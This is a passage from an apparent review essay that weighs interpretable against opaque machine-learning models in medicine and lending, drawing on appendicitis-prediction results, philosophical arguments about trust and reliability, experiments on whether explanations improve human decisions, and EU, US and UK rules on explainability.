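| Model | Regensburg: missed, of 86 | Regensburg: false alarms, of 116 | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 | Düsseldorf: false alarms, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

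The combined system missed the fewest cases at both hospitals, but it raised false alarms for 24% of the children without appendicitis in Regensburg and 61% in Düsseldorf. GPT-5.5 raised far fewer false alarms in Düsseldorf but missed a third of the cases. A different cut-off would change the combined system's balance between missed cases and false alarms.

These results need some caution because a language model wrote the descriptions from hospital tables, which makes them tidier than real notes. The combined system's Düsseldorf results are also identical in every figure to those of another classifier, LightGBM, on the original tables. This may be a copying error. If it is, the conclusion would probably still be similar, because XGBoost itself missed 19 cases and raised 38 false alarms on those tables.

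### Does medicine need to know why?

If the narrow opaque model is the most accurate one available, someone must still decide whether to use it on patients without understanding how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues that this can be reasonable, because doctors already use treatments that work for reasons they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century even though its mechanism remains uncertain.

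Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory predicted this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer more often than the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing is better evidence than an explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable means some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis they could have avoided.

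London also interprets the pneumonia case differently. London thinks the low risk for patients with asthma is correct as a description of the records, and that the only mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. Being able to read the model might even encourage this mistake if doctors take an association for a cause. London instead proposes approving each model for specific uses, as regulators do with drugs, testing it against usual care in trials that measure patients' health, and continuing to check it afterwards.

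None of the forecasting studies above meets this demanding standard, because they all used past records and did not measure whether patients became healthier. London's argument supports an opaque model that has passed a trial much more than one that only has a high AUC.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on how staff record data. In the Brazilian kidney registry, for example, models became less accurate when many treatments went unrecorded.

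### Can reliability replace understanding?

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a similar view with a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if an opaque system has reliably calculated chemotherapy doses, hospital staff have good reason to believe that its next dose is right.

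Evidence of reliability can come from four sources: checks against known answers and real data, tests of whether a result depends on a quirk of the model, a record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma object that transparency only moves the problem. If a second program explains the first, we need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to the two-rule loan model, whose rules are the computation. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that justified trust does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

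Doctors can disagree about what to do even when a model's result is reliable. Suppose a model finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection. To be safe, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to make the decision. They add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

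### What a test can miss

A trial covers only certain patients during a certain period, so it can miss a rare fault. If a model fails for a share p of patients, a trial of n patients has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including none of those it fails for. For a fault that affects one patient in 1,000, this chance is 74% with 300 patients and 5% with 3,000. Even if the trial does include one such patient, a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary error.

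A larger test at the same hospital won't expose a shortcut that works there. The appendicitis study may contain an example. Its 36 input values include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. Children who need an operation may well stay longer, so XGBoost could have learned to rely on this value. The published AUC of the combined system fell from 0.982 in Regensburg to 0.804 in Düsseldorf, but the study does not show whether length of stay contributed to the fall. Although XGBoost is opaque, anyone can find this problem by reading its list of inputs. That check isn't possible with an image model, which has no such list.

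A narrow task makes testing easier. The appendicitis classifier takes 36 values and returns one risk, so a hospital can measure its errors separately for groups such as young children or children with normal blood tests. A language model accepts any text, and even a harmless change in the text can affect its answers. When Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each description, the language models that diagnosed directly became markedly less accurate, while the combined system remained comparatively stable.

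Good results on one task also don't guarantee good results on another. Lee and colleagues used medical exam questions to fit a correction to MedJev's confidence. On a set of diagnostic cases, the same correction increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.071 to 0.112. A general model therefore needs a separate test for each use. Wasi (2026) argues in *Position* that large general models are a poor match for high-risk biomedical work. But a hospital can restrict a general model to one question with fixed answers, which makes it nearly as easy to test as a task-specific model.

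### Rudin's side of the argument

Rudin objects to using an opaque model when an equally accurate readable one exists, which is compatible with London's objection to giving up accuracy for readability. The practical disagreement is about how often readable models are less accurate.

The study by Wang and colleagues gives Rudin some support. On the dataset described above, logistic regression had a higher AUC than XGBoost on three of the seven outcomes, and on those three it had the highest AUC of all six conventional models. So a narrow model can beat a language model without being opaque. The evidence is limited because the researchers used default settings, which may have lowered XGBoost's AUC. The logistic regression also has more than 260 inputs, so a person can read it only one weight at a time.

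Reading a model also requires much less knowledge than understanding how a drug works. A doctor can see that a score adds two points for high blood urea without knowing why urea predicts death. London's safeguard of restricting a model to suitable questions works only if someone notices that a question is unsuitable. In the pneumonia case, researchers noticed because they could read a rule about asthma. London could rightly reply that a well-designed study would have asked how treatment affected the records, but its designers would have had to think of asthma, heart disease and chronic lung disease in advance.

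### Extra errors against caught errors

Bateni and Abdolali's results for ordinary classifiers let us weigh the two kinds of benefit. Among 200 children in Regensburg, XGBoost missed 1 of 85 appendicitis cases and raised 20 false alarms, while a single decision tree missed 8 cases and raised 18 false alarms.

Suppose that missing a case does as much harm as ten false alarms. XGBoost's errors then add up to 10 × 1 + 20 = 30 units of harm, and the tree's to 10 × 8 + 18 = 98. Doctors will prevent some of this harm with either model. Let a be the share they prevent when they use the opaque model, and b the share when they use the readable one, after subtracting any harm from overruling correct answers. The readable model is better if

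b > 1 − (1 − a) × (opaque model's harm) / (readable model's harm).

If doctors prevent 20% of the harm with XGBoost, b has to exceed 1 − 0.8 × 30/98, or 76%. The table shows the same calculation for the 301 children in Düsseldorf and for a made-up pair of models that are almost equally accurate.

| Comparison | Harm, opaque model | Harm, readable model | Share doctors must prevent with the readable model |
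|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg | 30 | 98 | 76% |
| Düsseldorf | 228 | 457 | 60% |
| Nearly equal models | 100 | 103 | 22% |

When the models are nearly equal, readability only has to raise the share of prevented harm from 20% to just over 22%. At the two hospitals, doctors would have to catch most of the tree's errors, which would be difficult. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors people catch in practice.

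Readability can also prevent harm by exposing a hidden fault before anyone uses the model. Suppose doctors in Regensburg prevent half of the harm from the tree's errors. The tree then causes 49 units of harm and XGBoost 24, a difference of 25 units, or 2.5 missed cases. If XGBoost has a 10% chance of a serious fault that reading would have revealed, that fault would have to cause 25 extra missed cases among the 85 for the two models' expected harm to be equal. By comparison, the share of cases XGBoost missed rose from about 1% in Regensburg to 8% in Düsseldorf, which would mean about six extra missed cases among 85.

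A better interpretable model could change the result. The study did not test an EBM, and a lower cut-off might have made the tree miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

### Conditions for each choice

A narrow opaque model is easiest to justify when it remains much more accurate after a serious attempt to build a readable one. If the difference in AUC is below about 0.01, as on many of the credit and medical tabular datasets described earlier, choosing the readable model sacrifices little accuracy.

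Fast feedback also favours the opaque model. A hospital usually learns within days whether a child had appendicitis, so it can notice a rise in missed cases and stop using the model. A prediction of five-year cancer risk takes five years to check. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so a fault that wrongly excludes good borrowers could last for years, and reading the model may be the only way to find it.

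A task-specific opaque model is easier to justify when its data are stable. If it reads signals from one type of scanner under fixed settings, it may keep its tested accuracy for a long time. Hospital records, however, change whenever staff adopt new codes or treatments. An analyst can then look for the affected curves in a readable model, but must retest an opaque one after each change.

The choice also depends on whether someone can contest the decision without knowing the model's reasons. A suspicious mammogram usually leads to further tests, which check the model's answer independently. A borrower or defendant often has no such test and needs to know the reason for the decision to dispute it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act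 autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

The choice between a narrow and a general model depends on how many labelled cases are available and which outcome is being predicted. A clinic with few labelled cases may do best with a general model, especially if medical texts describe the outcome well, as they do death from severe illness. A model trained on the clinic's own records is likely to be better if the clinic has a few hundred labelled cases and the outcome depends on local practice.

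Some systems can combine these choices. In the appendicitis system, a language model processes the notes and a separate XGBoost classifier predicts the risk from 36 named values. An EBM could replace XGBoost, which would make the prediction readable while the language model still processed the notes.

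## Do people decide better with a model they can read?

In the appendicitis example, the readable tree made sense only if doctors in Regensburg prevented 76% of the harm from its errors, compared with an assumed 20% for the opaque classifier. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they come near that figure, because it depends on what they do with the parts of the model they can read, and test scores don't measure that.

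The answer may also depend on who is reading the model. A doctor or loan officer reads it while deciding a case and needs to know whether to follow its prediction. A developer or auditor reads it before anyone uses it, looking for faults that would affect many cases. A patient or borrower may want to read it afterwards, to understand or dispute the decision. Most of the experiments concern the person deciding the case.

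### The same predictions with the weights shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model was a linear regression that used either two of them (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and the researchers either displayed its weights or hid them. All these groups saw the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

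In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing their model's output. But on ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed their model more closely.

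The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices reduced to a tenth, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the displayed numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Guessing the model's output first may also have anchored them to a high price. In a third experiment, people estimated every apartment's price before they saw any model, and showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, it did harm again, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A lender or hospital could add such a warning to an opaque model too.

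The participants were lay people working online, and all of them used a linear model of apartment prices. A doctor might be quicker to notice an unusual patient. Even so, the model's weights were a completely faithful explanation of its predictions, and they did not help people catch a large mistake.

### Is it the explanation or the prediction that helps?

Some studies of readable models report large benefits. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype network that compares a patient's EEG with 45 stored recordings. Its average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the opaque network it was built on. The comparison slightly favours the readable model because it uses 50 seconds of each recording, while the opaque network was designed for 10.

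Eight medical workers, none of them EEG experts, sorted the same 100 recordings into six categories twice, two weeks apart. Each had the model's help on one of the two occasions, and the order varied between people. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Everyone improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

This design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The screen showed a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities next to a similar stored recording, and nobody saw the bar chart alone. People could have got the whole improvement by choosing the category with the tallest bar. One participant praised the probabilities, while another said the system was worst at finding comparable recordings.

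*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a model's prediction from the effect of its explanation. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head, first alone, then with a prototype network's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the parts of training images it was based on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and the explanation was a post-hoc heat map. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares predictions with and without explanations for 76 dermatologists.

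| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The prediction accounts for most of the improvement in the first two rows. The further gains with the explanation were not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to them because the explanation always came last. The ultrasound model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had used its estimates unchanged.

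The dermatologists' 2.8-point gain was significant, but 20 of the 76 became less accurate when they saw explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with predictions alone. Accuracy rose by three points when a doctor and the model judged each case independently and a second doctor settled any disagreement, a method that doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

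### What the experiments show on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received predictions alone by only 0.09. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, these advantages are about five points and one point.

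Even the small effect may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input mattered, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the prediction.

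Most of these studies used post-hoc explanations, so the average provides little direct evidence about models that are readable by design. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions. The clinicians in the EEG and ultrasound studies worked this way, so those studies are separate evidence. The ultrasound result is consistent with the average.

Explanations seem to help most when they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments from this point of view. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts, which is hard to do unaided. Explanations added little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they told people little they didn't already know.

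### Following a model that is wrong

Over-reliance means following a model's prediction when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce it by exposing a bad reason, or increase it by making a wrong answer look well supported.

The email study by Bogani and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that readable concepts can reduce over-reliance. Each person classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and the model was wrong about two of them. On those two, people who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time. Judging from the overall scores, both groups did about equally well on the other eight, so the concepts did not make people distrust correct answers.

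This result only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Overall accuracy was 81% with the answer alone and 83% with the concepts, which is not a significant difference. People without help were right 76% of the time.

If the two-point difference is real, it gives a rough estimate of how much less accurate a readable model could be without leading to worse results. The model alone would make 20 errors per 100 emails. People reduced this to 19 when they saw only its answers and to 17 when they also saw its concepts, preventing 5% and 15% of the errors respectively. By the formula from the appendicitis example, a readable model could then make about 22 errors per 100 and still match the results of an opaque model that makes 20. The appendicitis tree caused more than three times as much harm as XGBoost in Regensburg. Better human judgement could plausibly make up for a small loss of accuracy,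 but probably not for one that large.

Other experiments found no reduction in over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right in 33.7% of the cases where the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottleneck models with 104 people who played blackjack and 12 clinicians who diagnosed skin conditions. Seeing the concepts led people to agree with the model more often but did not make them significantly more accurate, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could correct the model by changing a concept did so. The clinicians made 93 changes, 14 of which changed the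 model's diagnosis. Because all the clinicians saw the concepts, we can't tell from their results whether the concepts helped them more than the prediction alone would have.

Explaining predictions with similar examples may carry a particular risk of overreliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people followed confident but wrong AI predictions more often when the AI showed examples than when it gave features or rules as reasons. This is a concern for prototype networks and for KernelICL, which predicts from similar past cases.

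Explanations designed to persuade can also make decisions worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, but lower among those who read one designed to persuade.

### Why some experts ignore explanations

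The average result of the ultrasound study hides large differences between clinicians. With explanations, one clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. The explanations made one participant lose interest in the model and stop looking at its predictions. Another wanted only proof that the algorithm was accurate. A third couldn't understand why the model compared an image with fetuses of completely different ages.

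Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not match how these clinicians think. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, while the model pointed to image regions that looked alike. Participants' average comfort with using machine learning for this task fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it.

Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts such as doctors and social workers and found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. Simkute recommends that developers work with experts from the start and design explanations around how those experts make decisions.

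In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several kinds of explanation while determining how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that followed clinical reasoning, but it also took more mental effort. Another kind let them check individual lesions but didn't show how the model had used those lesions to determine the cancer's stage.

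Experts may benefit more from studying a model once than from reading an explanation for every case. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first seen an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively, mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own. A GAM's curves or a short rule list would suit this use, because they show the whole model at once.

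Short experiments may also miss what people learn over months. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations can help people learn which features matter and when to trust a model. This is hard to learn without feedback, and participants in the EEG and email studies never found out which of their answers were right.

### The developer who looks for faults

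The apartment experiments also showed a small benefit of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by checking their model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants also had the bathroom weight on their screens but missed its importance.

The participants had to price one apartment after another, while the researchers could ask in advance which apartments would cause trouble. Doctors similarly found the asthma effect in the pneumonia data by examining what a model had learned before anyone used it on patients. Distraction during individual decisions is therefore weak evidence about what people can find in a planned review.

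A review can also succeed if only one reader notices a fault. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 20% chance of noticing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Reviewers with the same training may share blind spots, which would lower this figure. But a fault found in review can be corrected for every later case, whereas a doctor who notices a bad prediction helps one patient.

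The direct evidence on developers consists mostly of such examples, which don't show how many faults the developers missed. Some experiments come closer to a test. Furby and colleagues describe earlier work in which people chose which concepts to remove from a model after its data had changed. Removing the concepts they chose improved the model more than removing concepts at random, and almost as much as further training.

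Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. Across the six image models that Colin and colleagues compared, people's confidence in describing a model's features had a correlation of only 0.34 with how well their descriptions fitted the images. People may also be unable to fix a fault they find, as the failed attempts to steer Steerling-8B in medical triage showed.

### The person who receives the decision

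A readable model is useful to a patient or borrower if it helps them understand a decision and notice when it rests on a mistake. None of the experiments above measured whether people dispute wrong decisions more successfully when the model is readable.

The apartment study offers indirect evidence, because someone who can predict a model's output can also work out what would change it. People predicted the output best when they saw the weights of the two-input model. They predicted it worst when they saw all eight weights of the larger model, worse even than people who saw no weights. A refused borrower may therefore learn more from a short rule than from a complete list of weights.

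*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) tested people whose position is closer to that of patients. In the study, 4,302 lay people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Explanations improved their performance. But patients need more than an understanding of the report. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends explaining each result to patients in everyday words, including how uncertain it is and whether it changes their options.

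An explanation that is useless to the decision-maker may still help the person affected, who often knows facts the decision-maker doesn't. The applicant refused by the two-rule loan model had 15 satisfactory accounts on file. The loan officer learns little from seeing that number again, but the applicant may know that the correct number is 23, and with 23 accounts the same rules would approve the loan.

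## What do laws and regulators require?

None of the rules below bans opaque models outright, but some require reasons for individual decisions, while others require only evidence that a system works and that people supervise it. This difference affects whether people can challenge errors. For example, an applicant who knows that a lender has the wrong number of accounts on file can object only if the lender reveals that the number affected its decision.

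| Rules | A readable model | An explanation of each decision | Evidence of performance or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not required, but users must be able to interpret the output | On request, for most listed uses | Required |
| US credit law | Not required | Specific reasons for a refusal | Mostly left to other rules |
| US guidance for banks | Not required | Left to credit law | Expected, mainly of large banks |
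| US medical device law | Not required, but it can help some software avoid device regulation | Not required | Required |
| UK data protection guidance | Preferred for data about people's lives and behaviour | Expected | Expected |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as assessing credit or choosing job candidates, or because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

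*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. The phrase "where applicable" suggests that a system may lack such features. *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, is more demanding, since under it deployers should be able to understand how a system works. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but create no duties themselves.

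*Article 14* covers human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A provider could try to meet these duties with an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation tool, since the article refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available". But in the experiments described earlier, explanations often failed to stop people from following wrong predictions.

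*Article 86* gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the listed uses, including credit, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, a standard that Article 86 itself doesn't set.

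EU data protection law already gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit scoring case that a company does not satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula. It must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data to reach the result. A readable model makes this explanation easier to give, but a printout of the model's weights would not be enough.

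The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, but it also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the article's right to an explanation probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

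The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old opaque model, while a competitor that replaced its own with an interpretable model in 2028 would have to follow all the new rules.

The EU presumes that a system complies if it follows official technical standards, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems. That standard covers quality management, so companies still have no official measure of how interpretable an output must be.

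### How a general model becomes part of a high-risk system

A customer is often the one who puts a general model to a high-risk use. Under *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general language model. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and the model returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the model's weights haven't changed. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), it must then manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system or have it assessed, and register it in an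 EU database.

CERRE finds it uncertain whether an employer becomes a provider when its recruiters rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs. A low threshold for provider status would make many ordinary chatbot users providers.

The original developer may also be responsible. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind courts.

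The Digital Omnibus also expanded the original developer's duties to the new provider. The developer must share technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If it has, a bank that builds a credit tool on the system anyway can't rely on these duties to get help.

### Reasons for a refusal in US credit law

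Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and telling applicants only that they did not reach the required score is too vague. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. The commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. As Mondaq notes, lenders must still give reasons when they use sophisticated technology.

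The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, in force since 21 July, and none concerns refusal notices. The most important one removes liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that states can still act under their own laws. In 2025, for example, Massachusetts settled with a student lender partly over AI models that could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Refusal notices can't replace checks for disparate impact, because each applicant sees only one decision and the pattern appears only across many.

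Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes it as a tailored approach without enforceable standards.

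The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC, the regulator of national banks, calls novel and rapidly evolving. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that other AI models remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a neural network trained to predict defaults but not a general language model that assesses the same applicants, even though the language model is harder to test. The lender has the same duty to give a refused applicant reasons whichever model it uses.

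### One refusal through two models

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more. It uses inputs such as income, overdrafts and the money left over each month, like those International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes. A GAM, which sums one curve per input, gives the made-up contributions below, in log-odds. The last column shows the average for applicants the lender barely approved.

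| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution | Average if only just approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Monthly income | $2,800 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Swings in income | Large | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Overdrafts in the past year | 5 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Money left each month | $150 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Rent paid on time | 12 of 12 months | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.8 | −1.5 |

A total of −0.8 means a risk of 31%, so the lender refuses the loan. Regulation B's commentary allows a lender to find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. The reasons to give are overdrafts and money left over, which show the largest differences, at 0.6 and 0.2. Swings in income also raised the risk, but no more than they did for people who got a loan. The lender has to choose the comparison even when the model is fully readable, and comparing each contribution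 with zero instead would make swings in income the third reason.

The lender can also tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. If the curve for overdrafts is at zero for one overdraft, the applicant would have been approved with only one, because the total would have been −1.5 and the risk 18%. Having more money left each month would not have been enough by itself, since lowering the contribution from that factor to zero gives a total of −1.2 and a risk of 23%.

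Suppose an opaque model also predicts a risk of 31%, but for a different reason. It adds 16 percentage points only when an applicant has both frequent overdrafts and large swings in income. If either were absent, the risk would be 15% and the lender would approve the loan. SHAP, a common post-hoc method, divides a prediction among the inputs, and here it splits the 16 points equally. An applicant told that frequent overdrafts added eight points may wrongly conclude that avoiding them would have lowered the risk only to 23%, which is still too high for approval.

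| What the applicant wants to know | GAM | Opaque model with post-hoc reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted most? | Exact contributions, ranked against a chosen group | Estimates, which can mislead when inputs combine |
| Would one overdraft have led to approval? | Yes, according to the curve | Yes, but only rerunning the model shows it |
| What about two, three or four? | The same curve gives every answer | Each answer needs another run |

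Both lenders could send a notice that names overdrafts as a principal reason, which is probably all Regulation B requires. The lender with the opaque model can also give correct advice by rerunning the model with changed inputs. But if that lender's post-hoc tool named an input that hardly mattered, the notice would be false and the lender might never find out. A GAM would miss the interaction between overdrafts and income swings unless it had a pair term for them.

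### The UK preference for interpretable models

The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), goes further than the EU and US rules by recommending a type of model. *Task 3* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions advises organisations that use social or demographic data to choose an interpretable model rather than a black box. It gives the same advice for unusual data about individuals, such as phone locations or social media posts. A lender that uses location data should also record what the data are supposed to show about a borrower.

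The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that opaque models may be the most effective for images, speech and video. It says an organisation should use one only after considering the model's possible effects and checking that it has the staff and resources to manage the model. The organisation should also have tools that explain individual results well enough for its field, and record why it chose the model. The ICO warns that post-hoc explanation tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too heavily may mislead.

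This division broadly fits the measured results, since readable models lost little accuracy on most credit tables but often lost more on images. The ICO's list is less precise. It classes GAMs as interpretable and ensembles, which combine many models, as black boxes, so an EBM, a GAM built from many small trees, could seem to belong in both groups. The ICO also recognises that a very deep tree is hard to follow, so a method's place on the list doesn't determine whether a particular model is interpretable.

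The recommendations are advice on complying with the law and do not ban opaque models. A bank may, for example, run an opaque "challenger" alongside its readable model to look for useful inputs. If the challenger's results influence real decisions, the ICO expects the bank to explain the challenger to the same standard as the readable model.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly assesses whether a medical device is safe and effective. It has authorised many devices based on neural networks, so it doesn't require models to be interpretable.

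Readability can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A readable pneumonia score could meet this condition more easily than an opaque one. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, however readable it is. Mondaq reports that the FDA's final guidance of January 2026 deals with this boundary between supporting a professional and acting as a device.

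In August 2026 the FDA opened a discussion on devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. These questions are hard to answer for a general language model because each use needs a separate test.

### Changes planned in advance

Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes together with a device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again. For example, a company might plan to retrain a pneumonia model every year on new records and release the new version only if its AUC on a fixed test set stays above 0.85.

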